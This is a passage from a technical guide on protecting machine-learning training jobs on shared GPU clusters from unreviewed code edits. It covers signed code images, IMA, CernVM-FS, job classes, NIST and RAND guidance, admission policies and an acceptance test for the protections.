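| All | 14 minutes | 4 hours 40 minutes |
| 1 in 5 | 3 minutes | 1 hour |
| 1 in 20 | 0.9 minutes | 19 minutes |

Researchers would be right to reject the first row. The time in the last row is modest, and about half of it is the reviewer's. A second reviewer who also took nine minutes would raise the total to about 28 minutes a day. The result depends mostly on *p*, which a team can estimate from its Git history before deciding.

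The table leaves out the wait for a reviewer, which may be hours. Bo can keep working from the private tree, but colleagues who need the fix have to wait. For urgent fixes, a team could let one maintainer publish and have a second review the change the next day, though an attacker with one stolen maintainer account could then publish code that goes unreviewed until that point.

The fast path also keeps what Meta valued in live shared code, because Bo's private tree is on the same shared storage. Bo can debug a large job without the copying step and without giving anyone else write access. If Amara is helping, she can send her change through Git, and Bo can read it before running it.

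Other users should have neither read nor write access to a private tree. If colleagues can read Bo's tree, they may start importing unreviewed code from it for a feature they need, and their jobs will then change whenever Bo saves a file. Lincoln Laboratory prevents this with root-owned home directories, which Bo can't open to colleagues even when they ask.

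## Checking signatures on code from shared storage

A release tree keeps Amara's edits out only while the storage server enforces the restriction. An intruder who takes over the server, or a machine mistakenly given write access, can change a published version, and the compute nodes can't detect the change. If the publisher signs the code and each node checks the signature, nobody has to trust the storage to keep the files unaltered. The publisher can sign each file separately, sign one image that holds the whole tree, or use a filesystem that signs everything it distributes.

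### How IMA checks a file

Linux can check individual files with the Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), which is part of the kernel. *IMA and EVM Concepts*, part of the IMA documentation, describes two functions, measurement and appraisal. Measurement hashes a file when a program first uses it and adds the hash to a log, but doesn't block anything. Another machine can later check the log against the node's TPM, a security chip, to see which files the node used. Appraisal checks a file against a signature and refuses access if they don't match. The signature is usually stored in `security.ima`, an extended attribute, which is a small named item that the filesystem keeps alongside the file's contents.

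If the vision group's storage supported all this, appraisal would work as follows:

1. The publisher signs the hash of every file in `trainlib` with a private key kept off the cluster, and stores each signature in the file's `security.ima`.
2. An administrator loads the matching public key into the kernel of each compute node. The kernel accepts it only if a key that it already trusts has signed it.
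3. The administrator loads a policy, which lists the kinds of access that need a check.
4. When a program uses a file in a way that the policy covers, the kernel hashes the file and verifies the signature. If the check fails, the program gets "permission denied".

Amara might still be able to edit `loss.py`, but she couldn't sign the new version. Bo's job would stop instead of running her line.

However, IMA does not appraise file names. Its documentation gives the example that `mv` still passes when renamed to `rm`. In a code tree, someone with write access to the directories could move `loss.py` from version 2.3 into version 2.4. The file would keep its valid signature, and the job would run a combination that nobody had approved. A verifier that reads the measurement log could detect an old version or an unexpected name, but only after the job had loaded the file.

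### Lever's proposal for NFS

IMA signatures are useful on shared storage only if the filesystem can store them and send them to clients. *Integrity Measurement for Network File System version 4* (Lever, 2020) defines a new NFS file attribute for this purpose, `FATTR4_IMA`, which holds up to 4,096 bytes that the server stores without interpreting. A client fetches these bytes along with the file, and IMA on the client checks the file against them, so a dishonest server can't pass off altered code as signed code.

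Under the draft, anyone allowed to change a file's contents can also replace its signature. Amara could delete the signature on `loss.py` or overwrite it with nonsense, but she couldn't create a valid one without the private key. She could still make Bo's job fail this way, so the draft lets servers require more privilege for signature changes.

The client's policy determines what happens when a signature check fails. Lever gives three examples: under a strict policy, the client refuses files with a missing or invalid signature; under an audit policy, it only logs a warning; and under a disabled policy, it ignores signatures. Only the strict policy would have kept Amara's line out of Bo's job. That policy also makes signed files immutable in practice, because every edit needs a new signature from someone with the key. This is workable for a published release but not for a tree that people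 edit 20 times a day.

Lever presented the idea at the Linux Security Summit in August 2019, and Mimi Zohar, who maintains IMA's code, pointed out a gap. Lever described it to the kernel's integrity developers in *IMA on remote file systems* (2019). The client hashes a file once, when measuring it, but may keep using it long afterward. Linux keeps a file's contents in memory in small pieces called pages. When memory runs short, it discards some pages and fetches them from the server again when a program needs them. IMA doesn't check the new copies, so a compromised server could supply the genuine file for the hash and an altered page later. Large compiled libraries are the most exposed, because a program keeps reading their pages throughout a run.

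Hashing the whole file again for every page would be far too slow, so Lever suggested a Merkle tree. The client divides the file into blocks and hashes each one, then groups the hashes into blocks and hashes those, until a single root hash is left. Linux kernel documentation's *fs-verity* gives a typical case in which blocks are 4,096 bytes and the hash function is SHA-256, so 128 hashes fit in a block. A 64 MB library then has 16,384 blocks of content, 128 blocks of hashes above them and one block at the top. To check a page, the client hashes only that page and one block at each of the two levels above it.

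In Lever's version, the client would build the tree in memory when it measured the file, and the publisher would sign only the root. Zohar (2019), replying to *IMA on remote file systems*, liked the idea but wanted two other pieces of kernel work finished first. Lever had written a Linux prototype of most of the specification, but the draft was last revised in April 2020 and expired that October.

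More than three years later, a developer whose customer wanted IMA on NFS asked what had happened. Lever (2023), in *IMA over NFS*, answered that he had never been able to win support in the NFS standards group. One obstacle was that IMA's signature format is part of Linux and covered by its license, the GPL, while NFS standards have different terms. The other was Zohar's gap, which IMA's existing format didn't close. He thought a Linux-only side protocol could still carry the signatures for a customer willing to accept its compromises.

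### What NFS and Lustre support now

As Lever explained in the same reply, Linux's NFS code can carry only those extended attributes whose names begin with `user.`. That excludes `security.ima`, so an NFS client has no standard way to get a file's IMA signature. This still appears to be true in 2026.

IMA is under active development. The Linux 7.1 change log lists a newer signature format for ordinary files and a fix to how IMA detects file changes. If IMA misses a change, it might reuse an old result for new contents. In a January discussion of the problem, Layton (2026), in *[PATCH RFC] ima* mentioned that NFS can supply the preferred change marker only sometimes. Even plain measurement is therefore less reliable when someone may edit the file from another machine.

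Lustre developers turned IMA signatures off deliberately. Simmons (2016), in *[PATCH 18/29] staging*, submitted a change by Hongchao Zhang that makes the Lustre client refuse to store `security.ima`. The attribute was incompatible with VBR, the method by which Lustre recovers after a server failure. Zhang called the change a workaround until "the conditions are ready". It is ten years old, and newer Lustre releases may behave differently, so a site should test its own version. As root on a client, sign a scratch file with a test key and read the attribute back:

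```
evmctl ima_sign --key test.pem /projects/test/hello.py
getfattr -m - -e hex -d /projects/test/hello.py
```

"Operation not supported" from the first command means that the filesystem won't store the signature. ("Permission denied" may only be root squash.)

For now, per-file signatures are mainly useful on a compute node's own disk. A site can also use fs-verity there. This Linux feature makes a file's contents read-only, stores a Merkle tree for the file, and checks each page against the tree whenever the kernel reads that page from disk. That closes Zohar's gap, and IMA can verify a signature on an fs-verity digest. But fs-verity works only on ext4, f2fs and btrfs, which are local filesystems. The file's owner can still rename or delete it, so the directory containing it needs protection too.

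### Scripts and imports

Even with the files on a local disk, IMA may not check Python code, because IMA policies often cover only programs that the kernel itself starts. *Adding support for Linux IMA (Integrity Measurement Architecture)*, a thread on Python's developer forum, explains that the check depends on how a script is started. If Bo runs `./train.py`, the kernel checks the script, but if Bo runs `python train.py`, the kernel checks the Python interpreter, which then opens `train.py` as ordinary data. Imports work the same way, so `trainlib.loss` would go unchecked.

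An administrator can instead require a signature on everything that a program reads:

```
appraise func=FILE_CHECK mask=^MAY_READ appraise_type=imasig
```

This rule covers datasets, logs and checkpoints as well as Python modules, because the kernel can't distinguish files that contain code from those that don't. Applied to a whole GPU node, it would immediately stop most jobs. According to the Linux kernel documentation, a rule can apply to a single filesystem, identified by its UUID. A site could keep signed code on a small, separate local filesystem and apply the rule only there. The kernel still wouldn't check code that a job loads from anywhere else.

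Linux 6.14 introduced a more precise method, in which the interpreter uses a flag called `AT_EXECVE_CHECK` to check each file with the kernel before running it. IMA can appraise the file during this check. But the interpreter is responsible for enforcement, according to a comment in the kernel patch *[PATCH v23 8/8] ima*, and by default it is supposed to run the file whatever the result, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Executability check* (2024). The interpreter has to support enforcement, and the administrator has to switch it on.

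Python doesn't seem likely to add that support soon. In the forum thread, a developer said such checks were probably not being considered for the standard interpreter, partly because the project lacks the staff to promise that they would be complete. The developer recommended audit hooks, which let a site build its own interpreter that calls a checking function before it opens code.

That worry about completeness was reasonable. A March 2026 notice on Openwall (2026) described a medium-severity flaw, CVE-2026-2297. Python's loader for compiled `.pyc` files without source did not call the function that triggers the hook for opening code. A checker that relied on this hook would have inspected `loss.py` and missed a `loss.pyc`.

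Someone may also change a script after the kernel has approved it and before the interpreter reads it, which is a time-of-check to time-of-use race. Salaün (2025), in *[RFC PATCH v1 0/2] Add O_DENY_WRITE (complement AT_EXECVE_CHECK)*, proposed letting interpreters block writes to a file while they use it. Christian Brauner, another kernel developer, rejected this, arguing that it would let programs make arbitrary files unwritable and that the fix belonged in the interpreters. Roberto Sassu noted that IMA can record such a write as a violation, but only for measurement, and that the check for scripts still needed extra code. On a cluster, IMA might not record the write anyway, because Amara would open the file on the login node, where the compute node's kernel can't detect it.

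IMA is therefore a weak basis for checking Python code on shared storage. It probably works best as a second check on a local copy.

### One signed image for the whole tree

A simpler method is to pack the code tree into one read-only file and sign that file. SquashFS, a compressed, read-only filesystem, can be stored as a single file. SIF, Apptainer's container image format, can also contain a SquashFS filesystem. The Apptainer project suggests such files for distributing directories with many small files, and Apptainer can mount one inside a container with `--bind`.

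After publishing version 2.4 to the release tree, the vision group's publisher could run:

```
mksquashfs /releases/vision/3f9c... trainlib-2.4.sqfs -all-root
openssl dgst -sha256 -sign publisher.key \
  -out trainlib-2.4.sqfs.sig trainlib-2.4.sqfs
```

The signature covers every file's contents, name, links and permissions. Moving an old `loss.py` into the image would invalidate the signature, which solves IMA's problem with names.

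Verifying the image on shared storage and then mounting it from there gives two chances to attack to anyone who can write to the image or its directory, or who controls the server. The first is between the verify and mount commands, when an intruder can rename another image into place, as with the swapped directories described earlier.

The second lasts as long as the job, because mounting an image doesn't load it into memory. The kernel reads blocks from the server when a program needs them, so if the job imports an evaluation module six hours into a run, the kernel may read that module six hours after the check. If an intruder has overwritten those blocks by then, the job runs the intruder's code. SquashFS has no signed hashes of its own to detect this, and keeping the file open doesn't help, because the intruder is writing to the same file.

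Copying the image to the node first and verifying the copy closes both openings. Root on each compute node would run something like this before the job starts:

```
#!/bin/bash
set -euo pipefail
name=trainlib-2.4.sqfs
src=/releases/images
dst=/var/lib/signed-code             # local disk, only root can enter
cp "$src/$name" "$src/$name.sig" "$dst/"
openssl dgst -sha256 -verify /etc/keys/publisher.pub \
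  -signature "$dst/$name.sig" "$dst/$name"
mount -o loop,ro,nosuid,nodev "$dst/$name" /opt/trainlib
```

The script copies the image before verifying it. In the reverse order, an intruder could swap the original after the check and before the copy. The node verifies and mounts only its own copy, so changing the original after `cp` has no effect, and tampering that alters the copy during `cp` makes it fail the check. Verifying before mounting also protects the kernel, since a malformed filesystem image can exploit bugs in the code that reads it.

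The protection depends on whether the job's user can alter the copy. If Bo's job made the copy in `/tmp`, it would belong to Bo, and any other process under Bo's account on that node could replace it after the check. Such a copy might be good enough against Amara, but not against a malicious package in another of Bo's jobs or an intruder who has Bo's password. The verification script and the public key need the same protection as the copy. If the verification commands were in `launch.sh` on the project tree, Amara could delete them.

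On Slurm, the natural place for the script is the prolog, which root runs on each node before a job. Slurm normally takes a node out of service when its prolog fails, so one damaged image could idle 512 nodes. It is safer for the prolog to log the failure, leave `/opt/trainlib` empty and let the job stop because its code is missing.

Sites without local disks can keep the copy in memory, which uses 2 GB of RAM per node for a 2 GB bundle. Another option is dm-verity, which applies a Merkle tree to a whole read-only disk image and checks each block as the kernel reads it. With a signed root hash, a node could in principle mount the image directly from shared storage and fetch only the parts it needed. Altered blocks would cause read errors instead of running. But a job that read a damaged block hours into its run would probably crash, whereas the copying script finds the damage before the job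 starts.

### How CernVM-FS checks every file

CernVM-FS, a read-only network filesystem from the particle physics laboratory CERN, has signing built in. Publishers can add or change files only through a central server called Stratum 0, according to MultiXscale's *CernVM-FS Terminology*. Mirrors called Stratum 1 servers copy the data, and compute nodes download from them and keep what they use in a local cache.

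Suppose the vision group has its own repository and Bo's job opens `/cvmfs/vision.example.org/2.4/trainlib/loss.py`. The checks in CernVM-FS's *Security Considerations* then run roughly like this:

1. When the node mounts the repository, it downloads a short file called the manifest. CernVM-FS's *Implementation Notes* describe it as the entry point to everything else. It contains the hash of the root catalogue, a revision number, the repository's name, a timestamp and the hash of the certificate that signed it.
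2. The node downloads that certificate and a whitelist of approved certificates. It verifies the whitelist's signature with the repository's public master key, which the administrator has installed on the node beforehand, and checks that the whitelist hasn't expired.
3. If the certificate is on the whitelist, the node uses it to verify the signature on the manifest.
4. The node downloads the root catalogue and compares its hash with the one in the manifest. Catalogues list files and directories with the hashes of their contents. Large repositories divide the list into nested catalogues, and each parent holds the hashes of its children.
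5. The node follows the catalogues to `loss.py`, downloads the contents and compares their hash with the catalogue's before Python gets to read them.

This is a Merkle tree over a whole repository, so one signature on the manifest covers every file, including its name and location. A hostile mirror can withhold files, but it can't alter one without causing a hash mismatch. It also can't roll a node back to an old release if the node has cached a newer revision, because the node rejects anything older. A node with an empty cache has no earlier revision to compare against, so it relies on the manifest's timestamp.

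The node checks data when it downloads it but not when it reads it from the cache, so users must not be able to write to the cache. Normally they can't, because the client runs under its own account. But some clusters with diskless nodes keep the cache on Lustre or another shared filesystem, and anyone who can write to it there can again supply unsigned code. The default hash function, SHA-1, is also a weakness, because researchers can create two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. A dishonest contributor could prepare a harmless file and a harmful one that share a hash, then get the harmless one approved, though an intruder could not use this method to imitate an existing `loss.py`. A new repository should use SHAKE-128, which CernVM-FS also supports.

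The private key that signs manifests has to be available on the publishing machine, so an intruder there can publish anything. CernVM-FS recommends keeping the master key on a smart card. After a break-in, the holder of the master key can sign a new whitelist that omits the stolen certificate, without changing the nodes. An intruder who controls a mirror might keep serving the old whitelist until it expires. An older CernVM-FS note gives a whitelist's lifetime as 30 days.

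### EESSI

The European Environment for Scientific Software Installations (EESSI) uses CernVM-FS to distribute scientific programs to clusters. In June, EESSI (2026) reported more than 2,000 software installations for each type of processor it supports. A user runs one initialization script to detect the processor and GPU, then loads a program such as GROMACS with `module load`. The node downloads only the files that the program opens.

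Every check depends on the node having the right public key for EESSI. The standard CernVM-FS configuration package contains the key for a repository called `cvmfs-config.cern.ch`, which supplies the settings and keys for other repositories, including `software.eessi.io`, according to EESSI's client instructions. Whoever controls the configuration repository could therefore presumably give nodes a different key for EESSI. A site that doesn't want to depend on that repository can install the package `cvmfs-config-eessi`, which puts the key on the node itself, as EESSI's *Introduction to CernVM-FS* (2025) shows.

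EESSI is good evidence that signed distribution works for a large collection of shared software, but weaker evidence that it works for code a research team changes every day. Bo could load standard tools from EESSI and still import `trainlib` from the project tree, and Amara's edit would still reach the job. To cover `trainlib`, the group would have to run its own repository. CernVM-FS's *Creating a Repository (Stratum 0)* shows that one command, `cvmfs_server mkfs`, creates the repository along with its certificate and master key. Someone then has to maintain the servers and mirrors. CernVM-FS also sends data unencrypted by default, so a team with confidential code has to set up HTTPS and client authentication.

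### The cost on 512 nodes

Suppose that Bo's job runs on 512 nodes with eight GPUs each and needs a signed 2 GB bundle of code. These are invented but plausible speeds:

- The shared storage can send 40 GB/s in total.
- Each node can receive data and write it to its local disk at 2 GB/s.
- Each node can calculate a SHA-256 hash at 1 GB/s.

If every node copies the bundle, the storage must send 512 × 2 GB = 1,024 GB, which takes 25.6 seconds at 40 GB/s. Each node receives only about 78 MB/s, so neither its network link nor its disk limits the copy. Hashing the copy takes another two seconds, and verifying the signature on the hash takes almost no time.

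| Method | Data read from shared storage | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Copy to every node, then hash the copy | 1,024 GB | 27.6 seconds |
| Hash on shared storage, without copying | 1,024 GB | 25.6 seconds |
| Copy to one node, then pass from node to node | 2 GB | 12 seconds |
| Restart with the copy still on every node | None | 2 seconds |

Checking the bundle on shared storage saves only two seconds, because each node has to read all 2 GB to calculate the hash. Speed is therefore little reason to accept the weaker method.

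In the third row, one node fetches the bundle in one second, and in each following second every node that has a copy sends it to one that doesn't. After nine doublings, all 512 nodes have it. Each node verifies its own copy, so it doesn't have to trust the sender.

With 4,096 GPUs waiting, 27.6 seconds amounts to about 31 GPU-hours. At the Llama 3 run's rate of 420 starts in 54 days, copying the bundle at every start would take 3.2 hours, or 0.25% of the run. If the nodes keep their copies, the total falls to about 14 minutes, plus the time to copy the bundle to any replacement nodes. Enabling fs-verity on the copy would save most of those 14 minutes, because the kernel can report an fs-verity digest in constant time. The publisher would then have to sign that digest instead of the ordinary hash.

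The result depends mainly on the storage. A single NFS server that sends 5 GB/s would need 205 seconds, and the job would spend about 235 GPU-hours waiting. Such a site should pass copies between nodes, or use CernVM-FS or dm-verity to download only what the job opens. If that were a tenth of the bundle, the same server would need about 20 seconds. The example also leaves out the time a job saves when it imports thousands of small files from its own disk instead of looking each one up on a busy server.

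### Choosing a method

| | IMA signatures on files | Signed image, copied to the node | CernVM-FS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Contents of the files that the policy selects, but not their names | Everything in the image | Everything in the repository |
| Works with shared storage today | Not on NFS; doubtful on Lustre | Yes | Replaces it for code |
| A one-line change | Sign one file | Rebuild, sign and copy the whole image | Publish a revision; nodes download the changed files |
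| Revocation | Block the key or the file's hash on each node | Keep a list of refused digests on each node | Publish a revision without the code, or remove the certificate from the whitelist |
| People to trust | Holders of the signing key, root on the node | Holders of the signing key, root on the node | Administrators of the publishing machine, holders of the master key, whoever supplies the public key, root on the node |

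The copied image is probably the best choice for a team's own code on a GPU cluster. It needs only ordinary Linux tools, it works with whatever storage the site has, and an administrator can understand the whole check by reading a short script. CernVM-FS suits software shared by many teams or several sites, where downloading only the changed files justifies the work of running the servers.

With all three methods, as with a plain release tree, revocation affects a job only the next time it starts. An old release, such as version 2.3 of `trainlib`, also keeps its valid signature after the team finds a serious bug in it, so a node that accepts any signed image will still accept it. The job should request a particular version, and the node should check that it received that version, for instance by comparing the image's digest with the one recorded for the job.

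A signature shows who approved the code, not that the code is harmless. If a reviewer had missed what Amara's line did, the publisher would have signed it, and all 512 nodes would have verified and run it. How much the approval means depends on what happens before signing. If an automated service signs only commits that a second person has reviewed, the signature is evidence of that review. But if it signs whatever is in the project tree each night, anyone in vision can get code signed by saving a file before the service runs.

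## Deciding which jobs may use shared code, and testing the rule

Most sites need different signing rules for different jobs. Signing every edit would slow research too much, but without any signing, Bo's most expensive job would be open to Amara's edit. Sites also need to test whether their rules work.

### Three classes of job

A job's class should depend on what an altered line of code could damage or steal:

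| | Exploratory | Costly | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical job | Trying an idea on public data | A two-week run whose results the team will publish | Training or serving a valuable model |
| Shared code it may mount | Home, project and scratch directories | The release tree | None |
| Shared data it may mount | Anything the user can read | Datasets and an output directory | Approved datasets, the weights and an output directory |
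| What it may write | Whatever the user can write | The output directory | The output directory |
| Proof of the code | None, but the job records its commit and any uncommitted edits | A published version, named by its full commit hash | The publisher's signature, checked on a copy that only root can change |

A job belongs in the weights class if it can read valuable weights, whatever its purpose. If Bo's everyday account can read them, a line of code that Amara adds to one of Bo's exploratory jobs can read them too. Bo therefore needs a second account for work with weights, or the weights must be stored where exploratory jobs can't reach them. A large model's training run also belongs in this class, because it reads its own checkpoints whenever it restarts.

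No job should load code from an output directory. The `noexec` mount option stops Linux from running programs or loading compiled libraries from the directory, but Python can still import modules from it. Checkpoints should use a format that holds only data, such as safetensors, instead of pickle, which can run code when loaded.

A site can set the boundary between exploratory and costly jobs by comparing the cost of publishing a version with the expected loss from an unreviewed edit. At $100 an hour, the 14 minutes estimated earlier for publishing cost $23. Suppose an unreviewed edit ruins one job in 100, publishing would prevent this, and a GPU-hour costs $2. Publishing then pays for itself on any job that costs more than about $2,300, or 1,170 GPU-hours. A node with eight GPUs takes about six days to use that much, and 4,096 GPUs take about 17 minutes. These figures are invented, but a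 site can find most of its own in its accounting records.

### What NIST and RAND ask for

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has two publications on high-performance computing security. The first, SP 800-223, *High-Performance Computing Security Architecture, Threat Analysis, and Security Posture* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024), is a conceptual guide, not a checklist. Guo and colleagues explain that most of these filesystems rely on the machines that mount them to enforce access control. They therefore advise against mounting a filesystem outside its security boundary unless its protocol properly authenticates users. They note that teams may commonly share software built by users. They suggest measures such as limiting a container to the mounts it needs, checking critical files between jobs and hashing files to detect changes, but they do not ask for signatures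 on users' code.

The second publication, SP 800-234, adapts NIST's general catalog of security controls to these systems. Guo, Licata and colleagues (2025), in *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay*, a public draft, changed three controls that matter for shared code:

- For the control on approved software (CM-7(5)), a site may let users run programs they have written, because a list of allowed programs would need constant updates.
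- For user-installed software (CM-11), users may install what their work requires, and they regulate other users' access to it.
- The control on software integrity (SI-7) covers system software but not software that users install.

Under that wording, a cluster could satisfy all three controls while Amara's edit still reached Bo's job. The integrity control would probably cover the module files that everyone on the cluster uses, but not `trainlib`. So an auditor should not accept compliance with the overlay as evidence that a site has closed the channel.

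The draft also calls regular integrity checks of an entire parallel filesystem infeasible. That is reasonable for a petabyte, which takes about seven hours to read at 40 GB/s, but checking shared code is feasible because a node can hash a 2 GB release in about two seconds. Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026) published the final version in May. Like the draft, it tailors 60 controls, but NIST may have revised individual controls, so a site that has to comply should work from the final text.

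RAND's report on securing model weights (2024) asks for much more. It defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop. At the third level, meant to stop criminal groups and insiders, code that accesses weights should offer only simple forms of access and use as little outside code as possible. The organization should also compare its systems frequently with a trusted baseline. The fourth level, meant to stop most operations by leading state hackers, adds a strict list of allowed applications and requires all software to meet SLSA Level 3, a standard for building software securely and recording how it was built.

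The report covers only theft, not attacks on a model's integrity. Altered code matters for theft too, because Amara's line could copy the weights that Bo's job reads. RAND interviewed 32 experts, who largely agreed on the two lowest levels. At the two highest, they disagreed most about measures that would greatly reduce productivity. RAND later extended the levels to algorithmic insights, including those in code, so some source code may need limits on who can read it as well as who can write to it.

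The most specific requirements come from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that is drafting a standard for RAND's fifth security level. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) requires every system with direct access to weights to be in an isolated "weight enclave". Only tested and signed code may run there, and nobody may write code there interactively. The GPUs or other accelerators must verify the signatures themselves. Unreviewed experiments, including those that AI models write, run elsewhere on the network, on confined machines with limited privileges.

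This is a preliminary draft of a standard for defending against state operations with budgets of up to $1 billion, and today's accelerators don't meet all of its requirements. Few research clusters need that much protection. But the draft supports the same division between exploratory jobs and jobs that read weights, and it shows that even a very strict standard can allow unreviewed code.

### Where to enforce the rule

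The most reliable way to keep a job away from a directory is to run it on nodes that don't mount the directory. For the weights class, a site can set aside nodes without `/home` or `/projects` and have the storage server refuse those mounts to them, so users can't expose the directories through container options. However, these nodes may be idle while exploratory jobs wait for other nodes.

On Kubernetes, an admission policy can check the volumes in each pod. This one is for costly jobs:

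```
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicy
metadata:
  name: costly-jobs
spec:
  matchConstraints:
    resourceRules:
    - apiGroups: [""]
      apiVersions: ["v1"]
      operations: ["CREATE"]
      resources: ["pods"]
  validations:
  - message: "This volume is not allowed for costly jobs."
    expression: >-
      !has(object.spec.volumes) || object.spec.volumes.all(v,
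        has(v.emptyDir) ||
        (has(v.nfs) && v.nfs.server == "storage.example.org" &&
          (v.nfs.path == "/runs/vision" ||
           (v.nfs.path in ["/releases/vision", "/datasets"] &&
            has(v.nfs.readOnly) && v.nfs.readOnly))))
```

The policy allows empty temporary volumes, a writable output directory, and read-only mounts of the releases and datasets. Kubernetes would reject Bo's earlier pod because it mounts `/projects`. A second object, called a binding, selects the namespaces where the policy applies. The binding's action should be `Deny`, since `Warn` lets the pod through. Pods also need `automountServiceAccountToken: false`, because Kubernetes otherwise adds a volume that the policy doesn't allow.

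The policy checks only the names of the mounts. If an administrator accidentally made the release tree writable, the policy would still admit the pod. It would also admit a pod whose command was `python /runs/vision/test.py`, or one that downloaded code from the internet into a temporary volume. It doesn't cover commands that someone runs in the pod later with `kubectl exec`. On clusters where Slurm workers run as pods, it checks the worker pod but not the jobs that run inside it.

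This policy rejects all storage claims, such as `team-data`. A site that relies on claims would have to list the approved names and control who can create the objects behind them.

Slurm has a submission plugin, usually a short Lua script, that runs in the central scheduler. It can refuse a job or change its settings, which makes it a good place to assign classes. For example, if Bo asks for more than 1,170 GPU-hours, the plugin can send the job to a partition (a named set of nodes) for large jobs. The plugin also has to apply this rule when users modify a queued job, or Bo could move the job back to the exploratory partition.

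The plugin is a poor place to check mounts. Batch scripts often start their containers later with `srun --container-mounts`, and that command may be in a `launch.sh` that the plugin never reads.

The prolog can verify a signed code image and mount it for the job. But it runs before the user's container exists, so it can't check what that container will mount. It runs again if Slurm requeues the job, but not if `torchrun` restarts the processes.

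The container program's configuration can remove risky defaults. `mount home = no` in Apptainer and `ENROOT_MOUNT_HOME=no` in Enroot leave out the home directory. Apptainer's `user bind control = no` stops users from adding mounts. Users can get around these settings with user namespaces, so the settings mainly prevent accidents.

### An acceptance test

The test uses two ordinary accounts. `test-writer` belongs to the same groups as Amara, and `test-runner` to the same groups as Bo. Through the normal publishing process, the site releases a small package containing a module, `marker.py`, with one line:

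```
VALUE = "approved"
```

The package also contains the program that `test-runner` submits:

```
import os, socket, marker
print(socket.gethostname(), os.environ.get("SLURM_RESTART_COUNT", "0"),
      marker.VALUE, os.path.realpath(marker.__file__))
```

It prints the node, the number of times Slurm has restarted the job, the marker's value and the file that supplied it. In each trial, `test-writer` tries to make the job print `changed` instead:

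| What `test-writer` does | What it means if the job prints `changed` |
|---|---|
| Edits `marker.py` | The account can write to the file, or the job loaded a copy from the project tree |
| Renames the package's directory and puts an altered copy in its place | A directory higher up is writable |
| Points a link such as `current` at an altered copy | The job follows a link that others can replace |
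| Renames another image over the image file that the job uses | The node trusts the file's name, or accepts any image with a valid signature |
| Makes any of these changes while the job waits to restart | The site checks the code only at submission or first launch |

For the fourth trial, the marker has to be inside the images. Both an unsigned image and an old signed one are worth trying, because a node may refuse the first but accept the second.

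The fifth trial needs a separate run for each kind of restart the site uses. On Slurm, `scontrol requeue` restarts the whole job, while killing one process under `torchrun` restarts the processes in place. On Kubernetes, killing a container's main process makes the node restart the container if the pod's restart policy allows it.

Before testing the protected classes, the site should run all five trials as exploratory jobs from a group-writable project tree, where each should print `changed`. If one doesn't, that test is faulty, and passing it later wouldn't show that the rule works. On NFS, the tester should wait more than a minute after each change for cached attributes to expire. The two marker words differ in length so that Python doesn't reuse old bytecode.

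For costly and weights jobs, a trial passes in either of two cases:

- Every process prints `approved` and the expected path.
- The job stops with an error from the check that was supposed to stop it.

The test fails if even one node prints `changed`. A timeout or a missing file doesn't count as a pass until someone has found the cause. After each trial, the tester undoes the change and runs the job again, and this time the job should print `approved`. Without this check, a cluster that refused every job would pass the whole test.

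If the permissions are correct, `test-writer` will get "permission denied" in every trial, so these trials won't test the signature check. An administrator should therefore repeat them by changing the test package directly on the storage server. Weights jobs must still print `approved` or stop. Costly jobs will probably print `changed`, because their class relies on the storage server to protect releases. A team that finds this unacceptable should move its jobs to the weights class.

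`test-runner` should also try to get around the mount rule, as a user in a hurry might. The account can request `/projects` as an extra mount, submit the job from a directory in the project tree, and set `PYTHONPATH` in `.bashrc` to a directory with an altered marker. If any of these works, the rule covers only jobs that users submit in the expected way.

A pass applies only to the paths and node types used in the test. It does not cover an intruder with root on a compute node, which requires the separate tests for user identity. Because the markers are harmless, a site can run most of the trials automatically every week and after each upgrade of Slurm, the storage or the container programs.

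### Exceptions

Some jobs will need something that their class forbids. For example, Bo may have to add print statements to a job that hangs only on 512 nodes, so a costly job would be running unreviewed code.

Whoever approves an exception should be accountable for any damage it causes, and should never be the person who requested it. For a costly job, the approver could be the project's leader. For a weights job, two people should approve, one of them responsible for the weights. Thiergart and colleagues likewise require dual authorization for critical operations on the models they cover.

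Each exception should name one user, one directory and an end date. A file that only root can write is enough to hold them:

```
# user  class   directory         until       approved by  reason
bo      costly  /projects/vision  2026-12-12  dana         hang on 512 nodes
```

The program that enforces the rule reads this file and ignores expired entries, so nobody has to remember to remove them. RAND asks for enforcement through code like this at its third level. The program should check the date every time a job starts or restarts. Otherwise, a job that began under a one-week exception could keep loading live code for months. For a weights job, the exception should end when the job does.

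The share of jobs that run under an exception shows how well the rule fits the work. Here is an invented example:

| Month | Costly jobs | With an exception | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 400 | 8 | 2% |
| Second | 410 | 25 | 6% |
| Third | 420 | 63 | 15% |

By the third month, about one costly job in seven runs under an exception to the rule, and approvers have probably stopped reading the requests carefully. Suppose that 45 of the 63 users needed exceptions because they were waiting for a reviewer, 12 because they were debugging large jobs and six for other reasons. The site then needs more reviewers, not stricter approvers. It could also add a class for large debugging jobs that allows live code but limits each job to two hours and blocks access to weights. If one exception keeps getting renewed, the site should either change the rule or end the exception.

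A very low count can also mean that users have found a way around the rule. Bo could split a two-week run into 14 one-day jobs, each small enough to count as exploratory. Adding up GPU-hours by project over a month, instead of by job, would reveal this.
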